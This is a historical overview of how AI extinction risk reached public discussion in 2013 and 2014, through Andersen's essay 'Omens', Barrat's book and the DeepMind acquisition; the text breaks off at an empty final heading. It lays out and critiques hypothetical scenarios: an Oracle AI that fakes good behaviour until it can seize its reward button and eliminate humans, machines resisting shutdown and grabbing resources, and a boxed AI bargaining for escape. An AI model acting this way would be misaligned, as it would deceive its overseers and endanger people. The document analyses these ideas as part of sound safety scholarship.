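# AI risk in public discourse before Bostrom's Superintelligence, 2013 to mid-2014

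## The Future of Humanity Institute and Ross Andersen's essay "Omens" (February 2013)

Between early 2013 and the summer of 2014, the idea that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) might one day drive humanity extinct reached the general public through a magazine essay, a popular book, press reports about the sale of a company and an op-ed by famous scientists. Until then, it had circulated mostly among a few researchers and on internet forums. In July 2014 the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, which became a bestseller.

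Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means a machine able to achieve goals across as wide a range of tasks as a human can. A chess program does not qualify, however well it plays. A superintelligence would be far better than the best humans at nearly every kind of thinking. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good proposed a path from AGI to superintelligence, the intelligence explosion, in which a machine able to improve its own design could do so repeatedly and leave humans far behind. The writer Vernor Vinge used the word "singularity" for the point at which machines surpass humans and the future becomes hard to predict. Bostrom (2012), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, defines an existential risk as one that threatens either early extinction or the permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential.

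Hardly anyone studied AI risk for a living. Bostrom had founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford in 2005 with a small part of the computing entrepreneur James Martin's gift of more than £70 million to the university. Ough (2025) writes in *The Misfit Prodigy* that the first grant was enough to fund a few people for three years. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit that Eliezer Yudkowsky had founded in 2000, worked outside academia on how to build an AI with safe goals. It was called the Singularity Institute until early 2013. The philosopher Huw Price, the astronomer Martin Rees and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn had started the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge in 2012.

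AI was good at single tasks, such as searching the web or winning at *Jeopardy!*, but nobody had come close to AGI. In 2012, though, a team under Geoffrey Hinton at the University of Toronto had made a large advance in deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, which engineers were applying to computer vision and speech recognition. Expert guesses about how long AGI would take varied widely. *The Road Ahead*, a later set of slides by Bostrom, gives combined median dates from four groups of respondents: 2022 for a 10% chance of human-level machine intelligence, 2040 for a 50% chance and 2075 for a 90% chance.

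### From fossils to machines

Ross Andersen, a journalist who had already interviewed Bostrom for *The Atlantic*, spent a week with him in Oxford in December 2012. The online magazine Aeon published the resulting essay, *Omens*, on 25 February 2013. AI takes up about a third of it. The rest covers fossils, volcanoes, stars and moral philosophy, and much of this material comes before the first mention of dangerous machines.

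"Omens" opens with a huge fossil thigh bone that the Oxford professor Robert Plot received from a local quarry in 1676. Plot thought it came from a giant human drowned in the biblical flood, but it belonged to a Megalosaurus. Andersen then considers the natural disasters that could wipe out humans as the dinosaurs were wiped out, and finds most of them less frightening than they look. No nearby star seems about to explode. Astronomers watch for asteroids and could probably push one off course. The eruption of the Toba supervolcano some 70,000 years ago cut the human population to a few thousand breeding pairs, but the species recovered. Bostrom told Andersen that even a recovery lasting 100,000 years would be a brief pause on a cosmic timescale.

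The reasoning behind this calm is clearer in Bostrom's 2012 paper than in the essay. Humans have survived natural hazards for hundreds of thousands of years, so one of them is unlikely to wipe out the species in the next hundred. New technologies have no such record. Bostrom concedes in a footnote that the record may make the past look safer than it was, because only survivors can look back on it. The argument is also incomplete, because the lack of a record with a technology removes a reason for confidence without giving a reason for alarm. That would require an explanation of how a particular technology could kill everybody.

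Andersen writes that even a global nuclear war would probably leave some survivors, and so would fall short of human extinction. Engineered microbes worry him more, because small groups may one day be able to make them. He does not estimate the overall probability of extinction. Bostrom reports in his paper that people who had examined the question typically estimated a 10% to 20% total existential risk this century, but he adds that such figures rely heavily on subjective judgment.

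Andersen introduces AI by describing how Bostrom came to write a book about it. He writes that Bostrom began assembling notes early in 2012 for a survey of near-term existential risks. After a few months, the chapter on AI had grown so large that Bostrom moved it into a separate document and continued there. That document became *Superintelligence*, which was published a year and a half after the essay.

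The story seems to be right, though the date seems wrong. Anders Sandberg, a researcher at FHI almost from its beginning, tells the same story of a chapter that got out of hand, but his *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (2024) has Bostrom starting on the risk book in 2009. He also recalls an early manuscript of *Superintelligence* passing among the guests at an FHI conference in January 2011, which is hard to reconcile with a first set of notes in 2012. The earlier date affects how one reads the essay, because Andersen was reporting on a research programme already well under way. FHI had been turning towards AI for about two years before he arrived. It had hired Stuart Armstrong in 2011 and Daniel Dewey in 2012 to work on the technical side of AI safety, and in the month of Andersen's visit Oxford hosted an academic conference on AGI, followed by FHI's own conference on the impacts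 of AGI.

Dewey, a former Google software engineer who had sent Bostrom an unsolicited paper on the motivations of intelligent agents, supplied most of the argument about machines. He told Andersen that the human brain is unlikely to be the upper limit of intelligence, because people are bad at anything involving probability and took thousands of years to hit on natural selection, although the ancient Greeks already had all the facts they needed. Armstrong added that a small edge can be enough. The gap in intelligence between humans and chimpanzees is tiny, he said, yet one species has seven billion members and the other is endangered. His comparison shows what such a gap once led to, but not how hard it would be to create the next one.

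Bostrom did not think a clever machine would be hostile. He told Andersen to think of an AI as a force like a hurricane, strong but indifferent. A chess program pursues its goal ruthlessly, but only on the board. When a machine can choose actions in the physical world, the wording of its goal matters much more. A machine told to maximise human happiness might give everyone a steady dose of heroin. Dewey made the more general claim that most goals, pursued hard enough, are incompatible with human survival. A machine might take the Earth apart for solar panels, with no more regard for its inhabitants than a builder has for an ant colony.

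### The Oracle and the button

Andersen grants that no sensible community would hand its affairs over to such a machine. But somebody might build what Bostrom calls an Oracle AI, a system that only answers questions, and assume it is harmless, an assumption that Dewey's example addresses.

Suppose the Oracle is a reinforcement learner, a program that learns by trial which actions bring it reward. Someone presses a button on its side whenever it solves an engineering problem correctly, and its goal is to get as many presses as possible over the entire future. People expect it to get them by solving problems, and at first it does. It tells them how to build a flying car and adds safety features they hadn't thought of. Life improves, so people use it more and give it more information about the world.

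Then someone asks for a cure for a rare disease. The Oracle returns a gene sequence for a virus that should attack the disease and leave the rest of the body alone. People make the virus, and it turns out to be a microscopic factory under the Oracle's control. The Oracle uses it to convert much of the Earth into machines that guard the button and press it as fast as possible. Next it deals with threats to future button presses. Humans are near the top of the list, ahead of asteroids and the expansion of the Sun.

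The long stretch of good behaviour is uncomfortable because a machine that is really helpful would give the same answers as one behaving well only until it has a chance to do otherwise. The owners could therefore learn very little from a good record about which one they have.

Dewey gave no numbers, but some invented ones show why a machine with this goal would try to seize the button. If honest service brings 100 presses a day for 50 years, after which the owners retire the machine, the total is about 1.8 million presses. Seizing the button might bring one press a second for a million years, or roughly 32 trillion presses, but with only a one-in-a-million chance of success and no presses if the attempt fails. On average, the attempt would bring 32 trillion divided by a million, or about 32 million presses, which is some seventeen times as many as honest service.

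Dewey's Oracle behaves well at first because waiting makes the attempt even more valuable. Ten more years of good behaviour use up only ten of the machine's million years, and it keeps earning presses in the meantime. If its chance of success rises over that decade from one in a million to one in ten, the average value of the attempt rises from 32 million presses to about 3.2 trillion.

The answer reverses if the machine counts only the presses in its first year. Honest service is then worth 36,500 presses, and the one-in-a-million gamble about 32. A short-sighted machine is therefore safe up to a point. But seizing the button would raise its presses from 100 a day to one a second, a factor of 864, so it does better by seizing the button once its chance of success exceeds 1 in 864 (assuming the seizure itself takes no time). A short horizon thus gives people much less protection from a machine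 that would probably succeed than from one that would probably fail.

A critic could also object that Dewey simply stipulates that the machine's goal is the press itself. The trainers use the press to shape behaviour, but the trained machine might instead care about engineering problems, or have nothing one would call a goal. A child who practises the piano for praise may end up liking the piano. This objection is good but weaker than it first seems, because a machine that wanted to solve as many engineering problems as possible, over the entire future, would also have a use for more computers and a reason to avoid being switched off. (The AI researcher Steve Omohundro calls such widely useful aims the basic AI drives.) To rule out the danger, the critic also has to deny that the machine would pursue its goal without limit.

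Dewey's colleague Eric Drexler, the nanotechnology pioneer who joined FHI in 2011, later did something close to that. In a 2019 report, which Sandberg summarises, he argued that many tasks have little need for an agent-like system with its own goals, and that engineers and companies would be more likely to build and value other designs. An Oracle of that kind would answer the question about the disease without planning for the next century.

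The argument also depends on the machine's ability to act. The one-in-a-million figure is made up, and if the chance is below about one in 17 million, honest service is the better choice even over the million-year horizon. Dewey's story works only if the Oracle can design a working microscopic factory without building a prototype and everyone who handles the design misses what it is. Nobody in 2013 could say how likely that was for a machine that didn't exist. A critic can call it fantasy. The reply that a superintelligence would by definition find things its makers had overlooked is hard to refute and also hard to test, which is a fair reason to be wary of it.

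Andersen raises one objection, that people could lock the machine up, and Dewey answers that building a powerful enemy and then relying on the cage is a bad plan. "Omens" does not mention the doubts about goals and horizons. Everyone Andersen interviewed for the essay worked at FHI or, like the economist Robin Hanson, had a formal association with it. Hinton appears only as the subject of a question.

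That question was whether deep learning gave Dewey pause. He called the work important but said the really impressive results were hidden away in AI journals. His example was a University of Alberta program that had learned to play a version of Pac-Man from inside the maze, without being told the rules, by being punished each time a ghost caught it. He saw in it "little sparkles of generality". The example was a poor guide to where progress would come from, since deep learning drove the field through the following decade. Dewey was more careful about the size of the threat than the button story might suggest. He said people tend to think of AI as something on the scale of a new plastic or a new power plant, and don't grasp how transformative it could be. He was not sure whether it was the biggest risk humanity faced, calling that "a hypothesis we are holding lightly".

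### An empty sky and a very large number

The essay then turns from AI to space, which is where its title comes from. Bostrom told Andersen that he hoped NASA's Curiosity rover, then searching Mars for signs of past life, would find nothing. The galaxy is old and full of planets, and FHI's researchers thought a civilisation with self-copying probes could settle all of it in under a million years. Yet astronomers see no trace of anyone. Hanson infers that something, which he calls the Great Filter, stops dead matter from turning into galaxy-spanning civilisations. The filter may lie behind us, if life or complex cells hardly ever arise, or ahead of us, if technological species tend to destroy themselves. A vertebrate fossil on Mars would be very bad news because it would suggest that the early steps are easy and that more of the filter lies in the later ones.

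The silent sky may be evidence of some danger ahead, but it is weak evidence of danger from a machine like Dewey's Oracle, though Andersen doesn't remark on this. A machine that rebuilds its planet and prepares for the death of its sun ought to be at least as visible from a distance as the civilisation it replaced. If intelligent species usually ended this way, astronomers might expect to see what the machines had built.

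Andersen's last interview is with Toby Ord, a philosopher at FHI who had founded Giving What We Can, a charity whose members pledge a tenth of their income. Ord was aiming to give away £1 million over his career. He is the only person in the essay with real doubts about whether existential risk was a bigger issue than global poverty, and he had been splitting his time between the two. Still, he found it "increasingly plausible" that existential risk was the biggest moral issue in the world.

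He was drawn by a calculation. Extinction would kill seven billion people and also prevent the lives of everyone who might have come after them, who Andersen says could number in the trillions. Bostrom's paper gives a higher figure of 10^16 lives of normal length, assuming a billion people live on Earth at any one time for a billion years. Cutting the risk of extinction by a millionth of one percentage point would then be worth 10^16 × 10^-8, or a hundred million lives.

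Here, as in the button arithmetic, a tiny probability multiplied by the value of an enormous future outweighs a reliable near-term benefit. Anyone who finds the Oracle's reasoning unhinged has some reason to re-examine the philanthropist's. Bostrom acknowledges unresolved problems in reasoning about extremely small probabilities and offers the priority on existential risk as a rule of thumb. He also assumes that a life counts the same whether or not the person already exists, which many moral philosophers deny. Still, the case for working to prevent extinction doesn't depend on tiny probabilities if the risk this century is anywhere near 10%.

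### What readers picked out

The essay was widely shared for its length. The Future of Humanity Institute reported on its own site that the essay had been very popular and had drawn links and commentary. There seem to be no public readership figures, but several of the outlets that shared it noted what had interested them.

Jason Kottke, whose blog kottke.org has a wide general readership, focused on Dewey's story about the button. In *Will technology help humans conquer the universe or kill us all?*, he reproduced the story almost whole, called it "the most harrowing thing I've read in months" and recommended a video of yelling goats as an antidote. A week earlier, in *Are we underestimating the risk of human extinction?*, he had linked to Andersen's *Atlantic* interview with Bostrom, whose first example of a dangerous future technology was machine intelligence.

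The science and science-fiction site io9 also led with AI. io9's *Is artificial intelligence more of a threat to humanity than an asteroid* said the Oxford thinkers were preparing for the "intelligence explosion", a term Andersen never uses, and explained it as the moment when AI surpasses humanity in its ability to control the planet. This explanation omitted Good's point about a machine repeatedly improving itself. The item also omitted Dewey's caution, saying that these thinkers considered AI much deadlier than asteroids, global warming or nuclear war.

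*Terrifyingly plausible ways the human race could go extinct*, published by the business site Quartz, turned the essay into a ranked list. Prompted by the meteorite that had just exploded over Russia, it ordered the dangers from least to most frightening: nuclear weapons, biological weapons and accidents, AI, and the "cosmic omen" of the empty sky. It kept the essay's button example but attributed Dewey's words to Bostrom. It also listed AI among the possible explanations for the absence of aliens.

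Other responses to "Omens" gave AI little attention. *How long is humanity's future*, a post by the Long Now Foundation, a San Francisco group that promotes long-term thinking, picks out the human-made risks and the "fire hose of future lives" but does not mention AI. Paul Gilster, who writes the spaceflight blog Centauri Dreams, explicitly set the AI passages aside for the day in Centauri Dreams' *Bostrom* (2013) and concentrated on the Great Filter. He concluded that humanity needs a strong space programme, with colonies that could outlast a disaster on Earth, including runaway AI, though an AI like Dewey's Oracle, which was planning ahead for the Sun, would presumably reach the colonies too.

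Readers already familiar with the subject liked the essay as an introduction. On LessWrong, a forum that grew out of a blog FHI helped to start, the post *Well written article on the future of humanity* called it perhaps the best introduction to existential risk for a general audience that its author had read. The post singled out the material on alien goals and on the dangers of even an Oracle.

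The discussion under Gilster's piece was more contentious. One commenter called people who work on superhuman machines as dangerous as terrorists, citing *The Forbin Project*, a film about a computer that takes over the world. Another replied that a machine would lack consciousness, that humanity could not advance without AI, and that he saw no reason for superintelligent machines to wipe people out as long as people kept giving them useful information. But in Dewey's scenario, the Oracle was dangerous even though it was not hostile to anyone and people had given it information for years.

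## James Barrat's book Our Final Invention (October 2013) and its reviewers

Seven months after "Omens", the documentary filmmaker James Barrat published *Our Final Invention*, a popular book entirely about AI. In Smithsonian's *What Happens When Artificial Intelligence Turns On Us?*, he traced the book to 2000, when he interviewed the inventor Ray Kurzweil, the roboticist Rodney Brooks and the science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke for a television film about *2001: A Space Odyssey*. Kurzweil and Brooks were optimistic about intelligent machines, but Clarke expected humans to compete with them for survival and lose. This contradicted everything Barrat had thought about AI, and he began interviewing people who were building it and people who feared it. The podcaster Nikola Danaylov (2013), in *James Barrat on the Singularity, AI and Our Final Invention*, called the book the most thorough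 answer he had read to *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil's hopeful book of 2005.

Barrat acknowledged that the core of his argument was not new. He told Smithsonian that Good, Vinge and Omohundro had laid the foundations, and that MIRI and FHI were almost alone in working on the problem. He said he had added the claim that people would misuse AI long before it reached human level. His examples were the National Security Agency's mining of phone and email records, a scandal that year, and the battlefield robots that 56 countries were developing. He also asked developers what they were doing about the danger.

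The title echoes Good, who wrote in 1965 that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people would ever need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. Barrat reports that Good later came to see superintelligence as the greatest threat to humanity. In Fourmilab's *Reading List* (2013), the programmer John Walker explains that the invention could be our final one either because the machine does all the inventing from then on or because nobody is left to invent anything.

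### The chess robot and the Busy Child

Barrat expects scientists to build AGI this century, perhaps within a decade or two. He argues that once a machine is better than people at AI research, it can improve itself, which sets off an intelligence explosion. He says it also develops drives that nobody programmed, which may bring it into conflict with humans, and that the people building AI are hardly preparing. He concludes that AI is likely to drive humanity extinct unless people start preparing very carefully.

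Barrat took the claim about drives from Omohundro, who ran a small company called Self-Aware Systems. *The nature of self-improving artificial intelligence* (Omohundro, 2007) lists four drives: efficiency, self-preservation, resource acquisition and creativity. *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007) defines a drive as a tendency that an advanced system will have unless someone explicitly counteracts it. The term does not refer to urges or feelings.

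His usual example is a robot whose only goal is to play good chess. It has a reason to become more efficient, because a better search algorithm would let it examine more positions on the same hardware. It also has a reason to prevent anyone from switching it off, because it would then play no chess. More computers and energy would let it search deeper, so it has a reason to acquire them, and Self-Aware Systems' *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013) includes theft and murder among the possible methods. It has a reason to be creative because a new way of using what it already has, such as a new source of energy, might let it play still more chess. The reasoning is nearly the same for picking stocks or exploring space, but it fails for a few goals. For example, a robot whose only goal was to be off by midnight would not resist being switched off.

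Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, says his nine-year-old nephew has no trouble with the point about the switch. Omohundro had expected audiences to accept it too and start designing safe systems, but some people stood up at his lectures, red in the face, to object.

In his first chapter, Barrat illustrates the theory with a story about an AI called the Busy Child, which rewrites its own program until, after two days, it is a thousand times more intelligent than any human. Its makers have cut it off from the internet, so it tries to bargain for its release by promising wealth, longer life or protection from a rival nation. If it escapes, it may use microscopic factories to turn everything on Earth, people included, into material for its own purposes.

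Barrat says each rewrite takes minutes and makes the program 3% more intelligent. A thousandfold gain would then take about 234 rewrites, or one every twelve minutes for two days, so his figures are consistent. But they depend heavily on the gain staying at 3%. If each gain were a hundredth smaller than the last (3%, then 2.97%, then 2.94%), the program would never exceed about twenty times its starting intelligence. The gains could also grow, if a smarter program is better at finding improvements. Nobody in 2013 had data that could show which was more likely.

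In a review also titled *Our Final Invention*, on his blog Bayesian Investor, Peter (2014) called the idea that an AGI might become superintelligent in hours the book's weakest claim. He wrote that many people who had worked on AGI thought it too improbable to deserve much attention, and that Barrat gave them no reason to reconsider. The best reply is that a machine that took years to improve would still have the same drives. However, its makers would have longer to notice a problem, and other groups might catch up, so the first AGI would be less likely to take over the world. Peter wanted Barrat to discuss that messier case and to say whether someone who put the chance of a takeover at 1% should worry.

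The story also contains an error. Barrat has the microscopic factories copying themselves every minute and a half and passing 68 billion after ten hours. At that speed they would pass 68 billion in under an hour; ten hours fits a copying time of nearly 17 minutes. Walker noticed a different error, a reference to "Newton's second law of thermodynamics", and judged that such mistakes did not invalidate the argument. This one does not either, since the outcome would be the same at the slower speed.

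### Polls of the experts

To support the claim that AGI was coming, Barrat could cite a poll he had conducted with the AI researcher Ben Goertzel. They had emailed two questions to people who attended AGI-11, a conference on AGI in August 2011. According to Mills's *AGI-11 survey*, 60 of the more than 200 registrants replied. Nearly half of them expected AGI before 2030, and nearly 90% before 2100. About 85% thought it would be a net positive for humankind.

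The respondents were not typical AI researchers. The AGI Conference's *Announcement* described the series as the only major one devoted wholly to creating machines with general intelligence at the human level and beyond. Someone who thought this impossible, or centuries away, had little reason to attend. The respondents also used their own definitions of AGI.

For *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) surveyed a wider group in 2012 and 2013, asking when a machine would be able to carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human, and what would follow. The combined dates on Bostrom's slides come from this survey, but 72 of the 170 replies came from people who had attended AGI conferences in Oxford, and the groups differed a good deal.

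| Group | Replies | Median year for a 50% chance | Median chance of superintelligence within 2 years / 30 years after that | Mean chance of existential catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attendees of a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 2048 | 10% / 60% | 18% |
| Attendees of the 2012 AGI conferences | 72 of 111 | 2040 | 15% / 90% | 24% |
| Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 of 250 | 2050 | 5% / 55% | 6% |
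| 100 most-cited AI authors | 29 of 100 | 2050 | 5% / 50% | 8% |
| All | 170 of 549 | 2040 | 10% / 75% | 18% |

The figures for the most-cited authors are probably the most useful. The philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving identifies this group as the only early sample that avoided three common faults: too few AI scientists, too many AGI enthusiasts and no objective rule for choosing people. These authors gave little support to the Busy Child's sudden leap, but on average they put the chance of an existential catastrophe at 8% if such a machine is built.

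But most of the hundred did not reply, and sceptics may have been the most likely to ignore the questions. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a long-standing critic of AI, refused to take part and called the questionnaire biased and a waste of time. Müller and Bostrom pressed 28 people who had not responded and got three more answers, too few to show whether sceptics were less likely to reply.

Their survey also helps interpret the 85% in Barrat's poll. On average, attendees of the 2012 AGI conference put the probability of a good outcome at 53% and a bad one at 36%, including 24% for catastrophe. Someone with those views could still have answered "true" when Barrat and Goertzel asked whether AGI would be a net positive. The 85% is therefore weak evidence of how many respondents feared extinction.

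All these dates are old forecasts. In October 2023, Stein-Perlman, Salvatier and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance that unaided machines would outperform humans at every possible task by 2047, 13 years earlier than in their 2022 survey.

### The reviewers' objections

Some of the warmest praise came from people close to the book's subject. The bookseller Abbey's reproduces three endorsements in its listing. Luke Muehlhauser, then MIRI's executive director, wrote that nobody had yet produced a better book on what he considered the century's most important problem. The other two came from Michael Vassar, a former president of MIRI, and Huw Price of CSER. In the LessWrong thread *Upcoming book*, one commenter noted that MIRI's research featured heavily, and another found the book a decent summary of MIRI's and FHI's arguments. In *Our Final Invention: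 Is AI the Defining Issue for Humanity?*, published by Scientific American, Seth Baum, who studied catastrophic risks, disclosed that he knew Barrat, had received a free advance copy, found his research cited in it and was an unpaid adviser to MIRI. The other reviewers discussed here mention no such connection.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist at New York University, wrote about the book in *The New Yorker* that October, and the Oxford Martin School reposted his article. He expected human-level AI to take at least twice as long as Kurzweil's two decades, but he thought machines would probably overtake people before the end of the century. He objected to the argument about drives, calling it a "glib presumption" that a robot smart enough to play chess might also want to build a spaceship. He noted that Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion, had never shown any sign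 of trying to acquire resources.

Marcus himself replied that machines' goals might change once they could reprogram themselves, and he concluded that "Barrat is right to ask" what risks lie ahead. But Omohundro's argument doesn't depend on the goals changing. Deep Blue chose only among chess moves. It couldn't represent a power switch or a warehouse full of computers, so it couldn't work out that either would affect its chess. The drives should appear only in a machine that plans its actions in the wider world, and Deep Blue's behaviour is weak evidence about one. A critic can still argue, as Drexler later did, that engineers may have little need to build such a machine.

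Peter had a different doubt about the chess robot. If its programmers define winning by the rules of chess, turning the planet into a computer might well help it win. But they might define a win as whatever a human arbiter accepts as one. Software smart enough to take over the world might also be smart enough to understand what "human arbiter" means, and Peter thought it possible that such a machine would follow its makers' intentions. But the programmers have to give the machine its goal before it is smart enough to understand the concept. Peter wanted people who thought the machine would obviously follow those intentions to explain what it would do before it understood them.

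In Reason's *Is Skynet Inevitable?*, the science writer Ronald Bailey compared two fictional AIs. Samantha, the operating system in Spike Jonze's film *Her*, develops a will of her own without harming humanity, while Skynet, the defence system in the *Terminator* films, attacks it. Bailey wrote that Barrat considers a harmless machine like Samantha a pipe dream and something like Skynet practically inevitable. He thought Barrat made a good case and called the book terrific.

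Barrat makes extinction conditional on people failing to prepare, and in his first chapter he calls it a fallacy to expect a superintelligent machine to be homicidal like Skynet. He thinks it just as irrational to expect the machine to love people. He is partly responsible for being misread, because in the same chapter he asks readers to imagine waking up in a prison guarded by mice and how they would feel about the guards. *Smithsonian* illustrated its interview with him with a picture from *Terminator*.

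Bailey's most hopeful alternative was Kurzweil's idea that people will gradually merge with their machines and so never face a separate superintelligence. Barrat replied that many people would refuse the enhancements and that an independent machine would arrive first. He also told Smithsonian that humans are not reliably safe themselves, and that more intelligence might multiply their aggression. This second argument is stronger because it doesn't depend on a guess about which technology comes first.

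Baum was less convinced than Barrat that catastrophe was likely. He pointed out that there was no scientific consensus on AI risk like the one on climate change. Most AI researchers dismissed the idea of a takeover, and his own 2009 study had found AGI researchers divided. But he considered a major AI event much more probable than a major asteroid impact, which some organisations already took seriously.

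Barrat told Smithsonian that some of the many experts who disagreed with him thought human-level AI was too far off to worry about, and that others had contracts with the Pentagon's research agency and avoided subjects they considered political. He also blamed normalcy bias, the tendency to assume that a disaster that hasn't happened yet won't happen. Peter thought Barrat wasn't curious enough about the critics' reasons. In Peter's experience, critics who ignored one step of the argument had often rejected another step after some thought and decided that the ignored one didn't matter.

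Peter has the stronger argument in this exchange. An expert may have a bias and still be right, and a researcher who thinks AGI is a century away has a good reason to work on something else. Barrat's best evidence is what developers told him. Matt Miller (2013) reports in his *Washington Post* column *Artificial intelligence* that many of them assumed they could build friendly AI, but that most admitted under questioning that this was wishful thinking.

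Peter noticed a similar leap in Barrat's argument about Google. Barrat insisted that because Google thought AGI desirable, it must have an AGI project, although its research director, Peter Norvig, denied it. The reviewer concluded instead that Google wanted AGI but did not yet think it had the skill to work on it. Google's purchase of the AI company DeepMind in January 2014 is consistent with that reading.

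Baum mainly complained that Barrat gave only about half a chapter to what could be done about the risk. Bailey, writing for a libertarian magazine, mentioned the lack of grand proposals without complaint. Barrat acknowledged to Smithsonian that he had left the question of solutions open, but he did want AI developers to hold a meeting like the one at Asilomar in California in the 1970s, where geneticists agreed on safety rules for recombinant DNA. He also proposed a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency, with companies as partners, and described Omohundro's "scaffolding" approach, in which each provably safe AI helps to build the next. Baum suggested starting with a ban on high-frequency trading. Miller asked President Obama to set up a commission on AI.

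### Readership and the 2025 book

Barrat's speakers' bureau, Macmillan Speakers, calls the book a bestseller in *James Barrat* but gives no sales figures, and there seem to be no public ones. The book did reach people who didn't read LessWrong. Miller recommended it to *Washington Post* readers, and Yahoo News reprinted Baum's review, as Baum noted in the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's *New Review Of AI Risk Book Our Final Invention*. Barrat also went on television. R Street Institute's *Tonight on the Independents* lists him as the first guest on a programme about robots, followed by Robin Hanson, the economist from "Omens", who was "decidedly more upbeat".

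Barrat returned to the subject in *The Intelligence Explosion* (2025). He begins with the unreliability and legal troubles of generative AI, the technology behind chatbots, then spends three chapters on the intelligence explosion. According to the Publishers Weekly review, he argues that generative AI could lead to a superintelligence a million times more intelligent than humans, which would probably try to destroy them. His main fear is thus the same as in 2013, but he now has actual products to criticise. In *How To Maintain Dominance Over Artificial Intelligence*, his summary of the book, he calls for clear standards and precautions in AI development.

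## Google's purchase of DeepMind and the reported ethics board (January 2014)

AI risk appeared in the business news three months after Barrat's book was published. On 26 January 2014, the technology site Re/code reported that Google was buying DeepMind, a London AI company with no products, and Google confirmed the purchase. The Information, another technology site, reported that Google had agreed to set up an ethics board so that DeepMind's technology "isn't abused". It cited two unnamed people, and Google had not mentioned a board.

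DeepMind's founders were Demis Hassabis, a former chess prodigy who had designed video games before taking a doctorate in neuroscience; Shane Legg, a computer scientist from New Zealand; and Mustafa Suleyman, a friend of Hassabis from his schooldays. They wanted to build AGI but had not advertised this widely. *DeepMind and Google*, Hodson's 2019 investigation for the magazine *1843*, describes Hassabis stalling over the term in August 2010, during the talk where the company's name first appeared in public. He was speaking at the Singularity Summit, a conference run by MIRI under its old name. Hassabis had gone there mainly to speak briefly with the billionaire Peter Thiel, who funded the conference and later supplied £1.4 million of the £2 million that DeepMind raised. DeepMind thus had early links to the people who most feared what it was trying to build, though few newspaper readers in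 2014 would have known this.

### A purchase with few details

Google did not disclose the price, and the published figures differ widely. Re/code reported $400 million without indicating a source, as Reuters noted in *Google to buy artificial intelligence firm DeepMind* (2014), carried by Business Today. The Information reported more than $500 million. A British press report on the Oxford Martin School's website gives £400 million. That may be Re/code's figure with the wrong currency sign, but at the exchange rate of the time (about $1.65 to the pound) it equals $660 million, close to the $650 million in Sebastian Mallaby's history of DeepMind, *The Infinity Machine* (2026). Hodson gives $600 million. The later figures are probably more accurate, because more of the people involved had talked by then. Part of the gap may also come from money that the founders would receive only if they stayed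 for some years, which some reporters may have counted and others left out.

The exact price was unclear, but it was high for a company with nothing to sell. Re/code's sources, quoted in Reason's *Google To Buy AI Startup* (2014), said that Google was largely buying talent and that its chief executive, Larry Page, had led the deal himself. Journalists had little other information, and some wrote about robots instead. Google had bought seven robotics companies the month before, including Boston Dynamics, which had contracts with the US military. BGR's *Google acquires AI firm* (2014) joked in its headline that Google's robots couldn't take over the world until they became self-aware.

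The ethics board made such jokes hard to dismiss entirely. Companies rarely ask a buyer for safeguards against their own product, so reporters wondered what DeepMind's founders feared. Hollister, in *Google's DeepMind acquisition might be about search, not robots*, pointed out that the new staff would report to Jeff Dean, who worked on search, and not to the head of Google's robot projects. One of DeepMind's earlier projects had been a system that recommended products to online shoppers. Hollister suggested that the board might have more to do with privacy than with a robot uprising.

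DeepMind's research was less clearly connected to shopping. The Christian Science Monitor's *Google acquires artificial intelligence firm DeepMind* repeated a comment from *The Guardian* in which Murray Shanahan, a professor of cognitive robotics at Imperial College London, said the company was interested in deep learning and reinforcement learning. He thought deep learning would help Google make sense of its huge stores of data. Dewey's imaginary Oracle in "Omens" also used reinforcement learning, although nobody seems to have made the connection in print.

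### Legg's remarks on extinction

Bianca Bosker of *The Huffington Post* gave a more alarming explanation for the board in an article excerpted on an ethics blog in *Google's New A.I. Ethics Board Might Save Humanity From Extinction* (Currier, 2014). She linked the board to a 2011 interview Legg gave to Alexander Kruel, who was emailing researchers about AI risk for LessWrong. Legg said that human extinction would probably occur eventually and that technology would likely play a part. He called AI his "number 1 risk for this century". Bosker wrote that the prediction better suited "a ranting survivalist" than an award-winning computer scientist.

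Other outlets repeated the remarks less precisely. A site about notable New Zealanders headed its summary *Computers Number One Risk to Humanity Says NZ Scientist* (2014), although the fear was about a future kind of machine, not computers in general. The summary itself did explain that badly designed superintelligent software might threaten human survival.

The full interview is both milder and more worrying than the quotation. Kruel had asked how likely very bad consequences were if somebody built AI badly. Right after the sentence about extinction, Legg added that there was a big difference between extinction within a year of human-level AI and extinction within a million years. Over a million years, "probably" would be unsurprising for any species. For extinction within a year, he offered "maybe 5%, maybe 50%" and said he didn't think anybody had a good estimate. Bosker quoted the sentence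 about extinction but left out these numbers, which would have been the better story, since Legg had just joined one of the richest companies in the world.

Despite that fear, Legg was trying to build AGI. He told Kruel that safety research faced a chicken-and-egg problem, because nobody agreed on how a human-level AI would work and abstract analysis of something so poorly understood was bound to be unreliable. One LessWrong reader objected that people can study a design, and check that it is safe, without building it. That works for bridges because engineers already know how bridges behave, but Legg's point was that no such body of knowledge existed yet for AGI. However, his argument supports building only until the machine becomes dangerous, and it gives no way to tell when that would be.

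He also disagreed with one part of Barrat's story of the Busy Child. He expected the human team that understood a human-level machine to raise it well above human level, after which the machine might start to improve itself. He didn't know how fast this self-improvement would be, and said it could be very fast or impossible.

When asked what would be a sign that human-level AI was within five years, Legg suggested a machine that could learn a really wide range of games from what it saw and apply its understanding of one game to another. DeepMind was by then working on the first of these abilities. Its program learned to play old Atari video games, and in Breakout it learned on its own to send the ball behind the wall of bricks. Hodson notes that it would have failed if the paddle had been even slightly higher on the screen, so applying what it learned to other games was still a long way off.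 When a magazine asked Hassabis about the ethics board later in 2014, he said, "We're still playing Atari games currently," but added that the company was on "the first rungs of the ladder", as quoted by 9to5Google.

### Misuse and loss of control

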